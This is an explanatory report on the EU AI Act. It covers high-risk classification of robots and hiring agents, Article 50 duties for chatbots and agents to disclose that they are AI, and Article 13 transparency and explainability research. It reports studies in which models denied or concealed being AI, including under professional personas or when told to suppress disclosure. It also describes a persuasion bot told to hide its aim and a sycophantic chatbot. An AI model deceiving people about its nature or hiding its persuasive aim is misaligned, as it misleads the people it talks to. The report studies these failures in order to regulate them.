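**Factory robots.** A collaborative robot works close to people, often without a fence. Camera-based AI that detects a person in the robot's cell and triggers a stop has a safety function, so its maker's duties will now come from the Machinery Regulation. If the cell also has AI that rates each worker's speed, the AI Act's own duties would apply to that AI from December 2027, eight months before the machinery rules, because managing workers is a listed area. If a single AI system did both jobs, the amended text does not clearly settle which regime would govern it, because lawmakers added a rule for overlaps between Annex III and Section A but none for Section B.

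**Surgical and diagnostic systems.** Medical devices stayed in Section A. Software that analyzes retinal images and is sold on its own is itself the product, so it doesn't need to qualify as a safety component. AI that limits the force of a surgical robot's arm is part of a product and does need to qualify, which it easily would. Designers of both kinds of system work under the AI Act and medical device law. This may change, because the European Parliament and Council told the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where product laws in Section A already protect people as well as Articles 9 to 15 do. The corresponding AI Act duties can then be limited.

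**Home robots.** The Act does not exclude consumer products, but the Commission expects most smart appliances to fall outside the high-risk class because their failure causes only inconvenience. It makes exceptions for designs whose failure could be dangerous, such as door locks and child locks. A robot that helps a frail person out of bed would plausibly be high-risk too, if the law covering it requires an outside assessment.

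A companion robot that can't hurt anyone can also become high-risk if it recognizes emotions. The European Commission counts a smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood from voice or heart rate as emotion recognition, even if only the wearer sees the result. A robot that infers its owner's mood from her voice would count too. One that infers it from the content of typed messages would not, because text is not biometric data, although typing rhythm is. As with a medical device used at home, the provider of the voice-based robot would have to design human oversight for a system that has no overseer.

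The Commission lists an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as high-risk. To be high-risk, the AI must directly protect the network's physical integrity, which excludes a tool that only cuts pumping costs. Predictive maintenance is harder to classify. The Commission includes detecting the need for maintenance among the safety functions, but it doesn't treat a maintenance tool for gas pipelines as high-risk because separate safety systems keep working without it. An independent backup can therefore affect whether an AI system is high-risk.

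The system must also be intended for an operator that a Member State has identified as critical under the EU directive on the resilience of critical entities. The same pressure software, with the same alarm screen, can therefore be high-risk at one utility and not at another. The provider may not know which case applies, because operators need not disclose their status. The Commission says that a provider can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and that an operator can demand this in the contract without giving the reason. This is workable, but it means that the quality of an alarm screen depends partly on how the operator buys the system.

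**Hiring tools.** A tool that ranks applicants is high-risk even if recruiters can review and override the ranking. The Commission considers it enough that the output appreciably influences the decision, for example by setting out a shortlist. Software that converts file formats or sorts degrees into standard categories can be exempt, as can a job description generator if a recruiter has already set the tasks and qualifications. A generator that produces the qualifications itself is not exempt, because they affect who can get the job. The ban on exempting profiling also covers profiling of recruiters, so a tool that checks for departures from past hiring patterns loses the exemption if it evaluates interviewers' personal characteristics.

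### A general-purpose agent that screens applicants

An AI agent carries out tasks in several steps on someone's behalf. The AI Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" once, in a list of codes for the technologies that notified bodies may assess, and the code does not affect a system's risk class. The European Commission's draft treats AI components that together serve an intended high-risk purpose as one system, so they cannot be exempted separately. A hiring agent therefore stays high-risk even if one component only extracts text from CVs and another only writes summaries. Separable functions that do not feed into the decision can still be exempt.

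This rule helps only once a high-risk purpose exists. Suppose a firm sells an agent for everyday office work and never mentions recruitment. A customer's HR department gives the agent 200 CVs and asks it to pick ten people to interview. This use is clearly on the list of high-risk uses, and no exemption is available because the agent is evaluating people. But it is still unclear whether the firm has sold a high-risk system.

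On a narrow reading, whether an agent is high-risk under Annex III depends on the purpose its provider specified. Article 3 ties the intended purpose to what the provider specifies, and the Commission writes in the part on Annex III that a system whose purpose includes no listed use "cannot be classified as high-risk" by that route. The law firm Arthur Cox lists this rule among its main takeaways for businesses. On this reading, an employer that puts an agent to a listed use its provider did not specify would have changed the agent's purpose and might itself become the provider.

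On a broad reading, the firm's silence would make it responsible for high-risk uses. In the general part of the draft, the European Commission writes that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass" those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Screening CVs with an office agent is surely both, so the firm would owe the full set of design duties and the employer would remain a deployer.

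The two passages are compatible, because the one on Annex III refers back to the general part for the meaning of intended purpose. The broad reading is therefore probably the Commission's position, but it fits the Act less well. The Act separates intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside that purpose, but the Commission uses foreseeability to broaden the intended purpose. Article 25 also supports a narrower reading, because it covers general-purpose systems that become high-risk only when someone else changes their purpose. Once it applies, it will oblige the original provider to help whoever takes over its role, unless the original provider clearly ruled out such a change. If silence about high-risk uses were enough to make a general-purpose agent high-risk, there would seldom be a new provider to help.

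The broad reading has the better practical argument. Without it, a firm could advertise a tool for any task, earn money from employers who use it for hiring, and leave the design duties to customers who cannot inspect how it works. The Act's text also gives this reading some support, because sales material counts towards the intended purpose, and a promise to handle "any office task" arguably covers recruitment. The narrow reading seems stronger for an agent marketed with modest claims, and the broad one for an agent sold as able to do everything. The high-risk rules for listed uses do not yet apply, so the courts have not had to decide between the two readings.

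The Commission would not accept an exclusion of hiring in the terms of service if the provider's examples or product positioning promote that use. A ready-made template called "Shortlist candidates" would probably undo the exclusion, so templates and suggested prompts are a legal concern for whoever designs them. However, under the draft, the provider need only describe the limits clearly and coherently across all materials, and the agent need not decline the task. A provider could apparently stay outside the high-risk class through consistent wording while its agent ranks applicants for anyone who asks. A refusal or warning from the agent would do more for the applicants and would be good evidence that the provider intends the exclusion.

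If the broad reading prevails, most providers of general agents will presumably rule out every listed use, since nobody can design suitable oversight for hiring, policing and exam marking at once. An employer who uses such an agent to screen CVs anyway could then become the provider. Because the original firm clearly ruled out high-risk use, the employer would have no claim under Article 25(2) to that firm's documentation or technical help.

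## When and how must a system say that it is an AI?

A general office agent may fall outside the high-risk rules, but Article 50 still applies when it talks to people. If an AI system interacts directly with people, Article 50(1) requires its provider to design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under Article 50(5), this information must be "clear and distinguishable", reach people by their first interaction at the latest, and meet applicable accessibility rules. The AI Omnibus left both paragraphs unchanged, as the European Commission's *Article 50* shows.

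The duty has applied to both old and new systems since 2 August 2026. A chatbot released in 2023 must comply, even if Article 111 exempts it from the rules for high-risk systems.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the fullest interpretation of Article 50. The Commission approved their content on 20 July. The guidelines are not binding, but providers of chatbots and agents have little other guidance. According to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, there is a code of practice for labelling AI-made content, but for Article 50(1) providers choose their own measures in light of the guidelines.

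### Four conditions

The duty applies only if all four of these conditions are met:

- The system is an AI system in the Act's sense. An out-of-office email is not, nor is a set of rule-based quick replies.
- The provider intends it to interact, meaning that it can hold a two-way exchange. A face-recognition gate only collects data, so it does not count.
- The interaction is direct. If an employee drafts an answer with AI, reviews it properly and sends it herself, the customer is dealing with her.
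- The other party is a natural person, whether a consumer or a professional. Two programs that exchange data in the background owe each other no notice.

According to the European Commission, a company cannot use the third condition to avoid the duty by putting an employee nominally in charge of a chatbot, because the duty applies even if a human could step in. When a help desk mixes answers from a bot with answers from staff, the interface has to disclose which ones the AI generated, except those that a person has properly reviewed and sent.

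The CV-ranking tool from the earlier sections falls outside Article 50(1) if the recruiter only sees a list. If the firm adds a chat panel where she can ask why an applicant ranked twelfth, the tool meets all four conditions, and the firm must notify her that she is interacting with an AI unless that is already obvious to her.

### Which notices are good enough

Article 50(1) does not prescribe a technique for giving notice. The guidelines give examples of appropriate notices and of notices that are insufficient on their own, though some of the insufficient ones can support a proper notice.

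| Notice | Acceptable alone? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "You are interacting with an AI system", next to the chat box | Yes | Plain and visible where the exchange happens |
| A first chat message that mentions AI | Yes | Part of the exchange itself |
| "This is an AI-powered assistant", spoken at the start of a call | Yes | Explicit and timely |
| An AI label at the top of an agent's email | Yes | The recipient sees it before the text |
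| A tone or jingle | No | It can help blind users recognise the system but does not state anything |
| The bare word "assistant", or a human portrait | No | Either could describe a person |
| "Services on this website use AI" | No | It does not say which exchange involves AI |
| "This system uses LLMs" | No | It names a technology without saying what that means for the user |
| A clause in the terms and conditions or the manual | No | People often do not read it |
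| A watermark or metadata | No | People cannot perceive it during the exchange |

The Commission defines "clear" as noticeable, easy to understand and accessible, and "distinguishable" as easy to tell apart from other information and from the surroundings. A well-worded sentence in small grey type among the cookie and copyright notices would therefore probably not meet this standard.

The first interaction means each person's first contact with the system, so notifying one customer does not cover the next. The notice must appear at least once at the start of each session. Designers can easily get this wrong with shared devices, since a set-up screen informs only the person who unpacked the device. A delivery robot that speaks to a new passer-by every few minutes would need to identify itself each time it starts a conversation, and preferably also carry a permanent sign.

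Article 50 does not create its own accessibility standards, but the notice must comply with any that apply to the product under other EU law. Providers must therefore check laws such as the directives on public-sector websites and on accessible products and services. They must also consider age and disability when designing the notice if the system is reasonably likely to interact with children, older people or people with disabilities. The Commission includes any system open to the general public in this category, so most consumer products need wording that a child can follow.

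### When is it obvious?

A provider does not have to give notice that a system is an AI if this is obvious, given the circumstances, to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This standard comes from the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. Under the guidelines, the provider first works out who will foreseeably encounter the system, including people it is not aimed at, and how informed and attentive an average member of that audience is. The provider then asks whether that person would recognise that the system is an AI. The provider must be able to demonstrate the answer.

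The Commission wants the exception read strictly and limited to cases with "almost no doubt left". The consultation draft that the European Commission (2026) published in May contained neither point. The final text also states that people who know chatbots exist do not necessarily recognise one when they meet it. If the public includes vulnerable people for whom the AI is less obvious, the provider cannot use the exception.

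A coding assistant available only to professional developers passes the test, as do a diagnostic aid reserved for trained health professionals, an internal helper for staff who understand AI, and a voice function in an oven that only helps people operate the oven. The May draft also exempted AI-controlled video game characters in general, but the final text exempts them only in single-player games where no other human could take part. Realistic avatars in virtual reality fail the test, as do help-desk chatbots whenever users may mistake their replies for a human's.

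It is harder to judge whether a robot is obviously an AI. Visible mechanical parts make the AI more obvious, and close imitation of a living thing makes it less so. A robotic pet that looks and behaves much like a real animal therefore needs a notice. The European Commission lists humanoid robots among the systems the duty covers but does not include them in its examples of obvious or non-obvious cases, so their makers have to apply the test themselves. Metal joints show that a robot is a machine, but a remote human operator could still be speaking through it. Since Article 50(1) concerns whether people recognise that they are interacting with an AI, a humanoid robot in a public place should probably identify itself as one.

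There is evidence that people are often unsure whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. *RealityTest* (2026), a study linked to the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed a representative sample of 503 UK adults, of whom 62.6% could recall such a situation. Most of the situations they described involved customer service. Voices seem especially hard to judge. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners judged 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and did worse than chance, often taking AI voices for human and human voices for AI. Some participants in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) reported after a live call that they had never realised the other party was an AI agent.

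### What agents must disclose, and for whom they act

The European Commission's guidelines go further on AI agents than on other systems. Article 50(1) covers systems "intended to interact directly" with people, but the guidelines include any agent capable of doing so, whether with the person who gives it a task or with others while booking, buying or negotiating. If a provider cannot predict whom an agent will interact with, as is often the case, it must build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instruct it to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. Conventus Law, a legal news site, said a similar passage in the May draft meaningfully expanded disclosure from cases where interaction is certain to those where it is plausible.

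An agent must also disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". It should remind the person who gave it the task that it is an AI at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorising, reporting and validating. This includes steps where the agent relies on another AI's output instead of a human's.

The duty to name the person behind the agent is new since the May draft. It is hard to find in Article 50(1), which requires only that people be informed "that they are interacting with an AI system". Article 50(5) governs how and when they are informed and adds nothing to what they must be told. Even the guidelines' paragraph on the content of the notice mentions only that the other party is artificial.

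The Commission reasons that people need to know who delegated authority to the agent and who will answer for what it does. This argument has some force, because Recital 132 says the notice should enable people to make informed decisions, and a restaurant owner who hears only that an AI is calling does not know who will pay if nobody turns up. But a recital can only help interpret unclear wording, and the wording of this provision is fairly clear. EU lawmakers have also stated such a duty explicitly where they wanted one. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) contrasts the AI Act with the EU regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisements to name their sponsors.

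Naming the person therefore looks like an addition to Article 50(1), and a court might decline to enforce it. Designers should still include the name in most cases, because the Commission wrote the guidelines partly for the authorities that supervise providers, and the name adds only a short phrase. The difficult cases involve privacy. Someone who phones hotels to compare prices does not have to say who she is, but under the Commission's wording her agent would have to name her. It is unclear from the guidelines whether "a private customer" would be enough.

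### An agent phones a restaurant

Suppose Maria Keller asks an agent on her phone to book a table for four on Friday at 8 pm. The duty to inform both her and the restaurant falls on the agent's provider. The notices could look like this:

| Moment | Recipient | Notice | Source of the duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maria opens the agent | Maria | "You are using an AI agent." (next to the input field) | Article 50(1) |
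| Before the call | Maria | "The AI agent will call the restaurant and give your name. Call now?" | Guidelines, key step |
| Someone answers | Employee | "Hello, I'm an AI agent calling for Maria Keller. I'd like to book a table." | Article 50(1) for "AI"; guidelines for the name |
| The employee passes the phone on | Manager | "Hello, I'm an AI agent calling for Maria Keller." | The same, because the manager is a new person |
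| The manager asks whether the caller is real | Manager | "No, I'm an AI agent. I'm calling for Maria Keller." | Guidelines, disclosure when asked |
| The restaurant offers only 9 pm | Maria | "The AI agent has not accepted 9 pm yet. Should it?" | Guidelines, key step |
| After the call | Maria | "The AI agent booked a table for 9 pm. An employee confirmed it." | Guidelines, key step |

If the restaurant's own AI phone system had confirmed the booking, the last message should tell Maria so, because she may want to check.

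The opening sentence has to include the word "AI". "Maria Keller's assistant" would not be enough, because many people have human assistants. A beep before the greeting would not be enough either. In a noisy restaurant, an employee could easily miss the first second of the call, so it makes sense to put the disclosure after the "hello" and before the request. Designers should also be cautious about adding hesitations and sighs to the voice. Listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* relied on such cues to judge whether a speaker was human, so if an agent imitates them, listeners have only the spoken notice to tell them it is an AI.

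Calling agents often have to detect whether a person, voicemail or another AI has answered the phone. Providers are safer playing the AI notice on every call, including at the start of a voicemail message that a person will hear later, than playing it only when their software detects a human. *FEND* (2026), which deals with this kind of detection in outbound calls, warns that detection does not replace disclosure and that a system that mistakes a human for a machine may talk over the person or hang up.

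Disclosure is hardest to guarantee when a person asks "are you real?", because the answer usually comes from the model. In May the Commission only encouraged providers to ensure disclosure when someone asks. The final guidelines require it, and also require disclosure when the conversation suggests that the person is likely to be confused. Current models don't reliably do this. *RealityTest* asked 17 text models and 6 speech models directly about their identity. The models were given roles such as a bank's service agent, with no instructions about disclosure. The rate at which they disclosed that they were AI ranged from 8% to 92% across the text models and from 10% to 57% across the speech models. Adding one instruction to suppress disclosure brought even the best models below 30%. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did.

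Direct questions are also the easy case. When the researchers asked 784 people what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI, only 31% of the replies were direct questions. Other replies included questions like "Are you married?" and proposals for a video call. The guidelines' wording about questions "relating to its nature" may not cover these, but the rule about likely confusion probably does.

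Whether a model acknowledges being an AI also depends on the role the developer gives it. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked 16 open-weight models how they had acquired their knowledge and similar questions. The models acknowledged being AI in over 99% of answers under neutral instructions, but in only 36.2% when told to act as a professional such as a neurosurgeon or financial advisor. For the neurosurgeon role, adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the rate from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. None of the questions asked directly whether the speaker was an AI, so the study did not measure how often the models would have denied it.

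*Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes building a truthful answer to "Are you an AI?" into the model itself, even for many role-play settings. Until models give that answer reliably, a provider would do well to script the opening notice outside the model's control and test the model's other answers under the finished product's exact instructions.

### Reminders, habituation and what the notices achieve

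The European Commission thinks one prominent notice before the first interaction is likely to suffice for most systems. It expects periodic reminders in riskier contexts, such as AI companions, emotional distress, health or financial advice, complaints handling and the supervision of agents. It also expects them for systems that interact with children, older people or people with lower literacy. A chatbot open to the public could have trouble avoiding all of these categories. The Commission also warns providers against notices so disruptive that people stop seeing them, which it calls "banner blindness". It does not specify how often reminders should appear or how providers should decide this.

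A sensible solution is to link reminders to events. The guidelines mention interruptions and changes in the system's role during long voice calls, as well as the key steps of an agent's task. A reminder at these points is useful to the user, whereas a pop-up every ten minutes interrupts her even when nothing has changed. Maria, for example, needs to know that the AI has not yet accepted 9 pm, but she does not need to hear three times in a two-minute session that it is an AI.

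Two large experiments from 2026 suggest that people notice AI labels but hardly change their behaviour because of them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label. A second saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout. A third saw the same label plus the bot's instructions, including its aim to persuade and its orders to hide that aim. On a 100-point scale, opinions moved towards the bot's position by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with the label alone. The researchers could rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points. In the third group, opinions moved by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two.

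When asked afterwards, 97.8% of the second group said they remembered the label. This probably overstates how many noticed it, since 29.5% of the group without a label also said they remembered one. More importantly, 98–99% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so they learned almost nothing new from the label. This result fits poorly with the Commission's strict view of what is obvious, although people have more reason to expect a human at a help desk than in a survey chat with a fluent, fact-filled bot.

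Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A permanent banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on any measure, including trust. Its effects on how people viewed the chatbot were all below 0.08 standard deviations, well under what researchers usually call small. Banners warning that the bot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. No banner reliably changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The experiment was designed to detect effects of 0.15 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed weaker ones.

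Trust can fall more noticeably when people or organisations disclose that they used AI for their own work. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which such disclosure consistently reduced trust in those who disclosed. A chatbot identifying itself is a different situation, but these results may help explain why a company would prefer a discreet notice.

In both chat experiments, each participant had a single conversation, so neither experiment shows what effect a tenth reminder would have. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that a disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it. The experiments also did not test a phone call in which many people would otherwise have believed they were talking to a human, which is where an identity notice is most informative.

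According to Recital 132, the notice is meant to help people avoid over-reliance and adjust their trust. For text chatbots, the evidence so far suggests that the bare notice does little of either. In the persuasion experiment, the difference came from learning what the bot was trying to do, which Article 50(1) does not require anyone to disclose. The Commission's rule on agents is therefore easier to justify as policy than from the text of the Act, because the name of the person behind an agent gives at least some indication of whose interests it serves. However, the experiment disclosed the bot's aim, method and secrecy together, so the effect of a name alone is unknown.

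### Other notices, and the ban on manipulation

Under Article 50(3), deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by their biometric data must inform everyone exposed to them. The notice need not give the reason, though data protection law may require that. The European Commission suggests a pop-up before a game that records players' faces, or a sign at every entrance to an exhibition that sorts visitors by age. The owner of a home companion robot that infers moods from voices is not a deployer, so it seems that nobody has to warn her guests unless the maker also operates the robot as a service. Deployers must also notify people subject to certain high-risk decisions, and can combine the two notices.

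Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks in synthetic audio, images, video and text, and to make a way of detecting the marks available. Article 50(4) requires deployers to visibly or audibly label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An invisible watermark does not count as a label. Maria's agent generates synthetic speech, so its provider also has to consider marking the audio. The guidelines allow an exception for real-time content if nobody records it, marking is not technically feasible, and the listener knows that AI is involved. The spoken notice would meet the last condition.

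Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if they impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way. Telling people that they are dealing with an AI does not make such a system lawful. A companion app could state on every screen that it is an AI and still break the ban by pleading with a lonely user not to log off, if significant harm was reasonably likely. Most common interface tricks, such as a hard-to-find cancel button, would probably not cause significant harm, though consumer law may forbid them. The bot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment is harder to classify. It was instructed to hide its aim and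 moved opinions by about 13 points, but it is unclear whether a changed opinion on a policy counts as significant harm.

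## How well must users understand what the system tells them?

Article 50 requires only that people learn they are dealing with an AI. For high-risk systems, Article 13 also requires providers to make the output understandable enough for deployers to use it well. Article 13 sets no measurable threshold for how understandable the output must be, and researchers have disagreed since the 2021 proposal about whether it requires providers to explain individual outputs.

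### What Article 13 requires

The first paragraph of Article 13, as published on the European Commission's site, requires a system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent" for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Interpretation and appropriate use are separate tests. A recruiter may correctly understand that a score measures how closely a CV matches the job description, and still use it inappropriately by rejecting everyone who scores below 70 without reading their CVs.

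That transparency must also help the deployer meet its other obligations. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025), a paper for the think tank CERRE, lists several, including assigning human oversight, keeping logs, telling workers about the system and monitoring how it operates. A designer can turn these into questions about the interface. For example, can the employer see when the ranking tool starts giving nearly every applicant the same score? If not, the employer cannot monitor the tool properly.

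The second paragraph requires instructions for use, "in an appropriate digital format or otherwise", that are concise, complete, correct and clear, as well as relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers. Making instructions complete can make them less concise, and the Act does not fix the level of detail. Schnurr infers from the list of contents that deployers should get a selection from the technical documentation, summarised where necessary to protect trade secrets but detailed enough to draw useful conclusions from. He suggests extending model cards, the short standard descriptions that many developers already publish with their models, to explain how the model fits into the wider system. For instance, a CV-ranking product may filter applications before the model scores them, which a card about the model alone would omit.

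The third paragraph lists the minimum that the instructions must contain. The Act doesn't require any of these items to appear on screen, so the second and third columns of this table are a design judgement about where each item would help.

| Required content | Is a manual enough? | What the screen could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider's identity and contact details | Yes | A link for reporting problems |
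| Intended purpose | Mostly | A reminder when someone sets up a new kind of task |
| Tested accuracy, and known conditions that affect it | Only for the overall figures | A warning when one of those conditions is present |
| Known circumstances that may lead to risks, including foreseeable misuse | No | A warning when they arise, such as before a mass rejection of unread CVs |
| The system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, where applicable | Only to describe the feature | The explanation itself |
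| Performance for particular people or groups, when appropriate | Sometimes | Depends on the use |
| Specifications for input data, when appropriate | No | A check when someone uploads a file |
| Information for interpreting the output, where applicable | No | The meaning of the scale, next to the score |
| Changes planned at the first conformity assessment | Mostly | A notice when an update changes what scores mean |
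| Human oversight measures | Only for training | The controls themselves |
| Hardware, expected lifetime and maintenance | Yes | An alert when maintenance is due |
| How to collect, store and interpret logs, where relevant | Yes, for administrators | Little for the recruiter |

A provider can satisfy the third paragraph by putting everything into a PDF. The first paragraph is harder to satisfy that way, because it governs how the system is designed, and the person who has to interpret the output may never see the PDF. For example, if the tool often misreads CVs laid out in two columns, a sentence about this on page 40 will not help a recruiter who has such a CV open. The wording about digital formats seems to allow the provider to put parts of the instructions into the interface.

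Reporting accuracy for particular groups needs more care. If software that assesses skin lesions is less accurate on dark skin, a doctor needs to know that while looking at the patient, because it affects how far to trust the result. In hiring, a note beside an applicant's name saying that scores are less reliable for people over 55 would draw attention to her age and could lead the recruiter to discount her. The provider could instead show the figure for the whole applicant pool and advise recruiters to read every CV when the pool includes many people over 55.

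### Does Article 13 require explainable AI?

Much of the dispute depends on what "interpret" means. Schnurr distinguishes a broad sense, understanding how the system generally works and what it is good at, from a narrow one, understanding why it produced a particular output. Documentation can provide the broad understanding, but the narrow one requires either an intrinsically interpretable model, such as a decision tree whose rules a person can read, or a post-hoc method, which generates explanations for a "black-box" model that nobody can read directly.

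The argument that the Act requires explanations in the narrow sense relies on reading Articles 13(1) and 14(4)(c) together, since both concern interpreting the system's output. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) concluded from the proposal's version of Article 14(4)(c) that the law might indirectly require explanations of single outputs, because understanding one result generally takes more than an account of the whole model. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) had already linked explainability to the same provision, and identified a second kind, aimed at compliance, in the duty to document the system for assessment. Some compliance checks now use this reading. For example, *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists explainability as a requirement and has assessors look for understandable explanations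 produced by recognised methods.

The strictest reading of the law would ban black-box models from high-risk uses. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) raised the possibility of such a ban if the law required input data to be entirely traceable. It left the question open and warned that a ban might unduly hinder innovation in fields like healthcare.

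Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023) took the opposite view early on, in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*. They argued that the Act neither requires explainable AI, whose techniques have technical limitations, nor bans black-box systems. In their reading, the Act pursues its aims through human oversight and transparency, which includes documentation.

The adopted wording mostly supports them. Transparency has to be "sufficient" and of an "appropriate" type, which leaves the choice of means to the provider. The item on explanatory information is qualified by "where applicable", which would be odd if every system had to have this feature. A small change in Article 14(4)(c) also favours this side. Under the proposal, providers had to take into account "in particular" the system's characteristics and the available interpretation tools and methods. In the adopted text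 on the European Commission's site, the tools and methods come after "for example", so they are one possible aid among others.

Later replies have not settled the question. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) objected that the Act did not mention explainability and set no tangible threshold for transparency. It quoted the 2021 wording, and the first objection no longer quite holds for the adopted text, though the second does. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) reads the Act as promoting transparency by design over post-hoc explanation, which would favour models that people can understand from the start.

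Schnurr takes the position closest to Panigutti and colleagues. He thinks that information about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limits can generally satisfy the requirement, and that only some fields may need interpretable models or post-hoc explanations. He argues that whoever decides this for a field should consider the drawbacks, since a model simple enough to read is typically less accurate. Companies including Amazon and Microsoft supported the CERRE project and would benefit from a lenient reading, though CERRE attributes the views to Schnurr alone. His argument from the text is sound regardless of that support.

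However, "where applicable" qualifies two items in the instructions for use and does not appear in Article 13(1). A provider can therefore choose how to make the output interpretable, but it must make it interpretable. If recruiters in testing cannot tell good rankings from bad ones even with documentation, training and uncertainty displays, the provider needs something else, and explaining individual scores may be the only option left.

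When a provider does add explanations, they can be wrong even if the score is right. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) noted that an explanation tool may itself meet the legal definition of an AI system, and argued that the law should treat the tool and the system it explains as one unit. It also asked how anyone could certify such a tool for transparency. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes documentation for explanation methods, partly to help with the two "where applicable" items. *Assessing XAI Methods against AI Act Requirements* (2026) compares methods with the Act's requirements but leaves out how they present information to end users, reasoning that the law is typically concerned with content and reasonable clarity. This fairly describes the Act's wording, but the same content can lead people to different decisions depending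 on how it is presented.

### What explanations do to people's decisions

On average, explanations improve decisions very little when people already have the AI's answer. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People who saw AI predictions with explanations did better than people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who saw only the predictions by just 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). An advantage of 0.09 means the average person with explanations would outperform about 54% of people who saw only the predictions, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

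Even this estimate may be too high. The advantage was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it could have been due to chance. Haag also found no significant difference between lists of influential factors, comparisons with similar cases, and statements of what would have changed the result. Schemmer and colleagues' earlier meta-analysis of nine articles found a similarly small effect. We can infer little about a recruiter's list from either result, because Haag excluded ranking tasks and his averages combine studies with very different results.

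A large experiment with doctors was more encouraging. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 real cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the single diagnosis.

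Some of this advantage may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. An analysis that controlled for correct advice still favoured step-by-step reasoning, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format. They note that this also removed cases where AI support made a larger difference.

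The reasoning did not make the radiologists noticeably more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. They accepted 30.4% of wrong diagnoses with the reasoning. In the single-diagnosis format, they accepted 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the brief explanation was correct. With the ranked list, they accepted 63.3% or 80.0% of wrong first entries. GPT-4 put a wrong diagnosis first in only four to seven of the 20 cases per format, so these percentages depend heavily on a few cases.

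Other experiments found that explanations can increase reliance on wrong advice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared a bare prediction with three kinds of explanation written by a language model, with just over 300 participants. Participants relied on the AI more when they saw explanations, and much of the increase came from trials in which the AI was wrong. Their accuracy did not meaningfully change, and the most persuasive explanations made them much slower.

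By contrast, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a study of people without medical training who read radiology reports, found that explaining a wrong prediction sometimes helped. When both the reader and the AI had been wrong, seeing the AI's reasons led people to the right answer. One way to reconcile these results is that an explanation helps when readers can check it against something else, but not when it merely sounds convincing. Radiologists can compare the stated reasons with the image, and recruiters can compare them with the CV.

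Information that people receive before they start can also matter. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which domain experts could either make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI, and were paid according to their results. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's overall prediction logic judged their own ability more accurately and, as a result, delegated more often and more effectively. This supports the view that general information and training can partly serve the purpose of Article 13, though participants were deciding when to delegate and did not have to check the AI's answers.

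### Answering first, and seeing uncertainty

A designer might ask users to record their own answer before revealing the AI's, so that they can compare the two. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 223 dermatologists made 24 classifications each, first alone and then with AI advice. Their overall accuracy rose from 63% to 65%, going up by 3% when the advice was correct and down by 7% when it was wrong. Answering first therefore did not protect them from wrong advice, but because all of them answered first, the study cannot show whether seeing the advice immediately would have been even worse.

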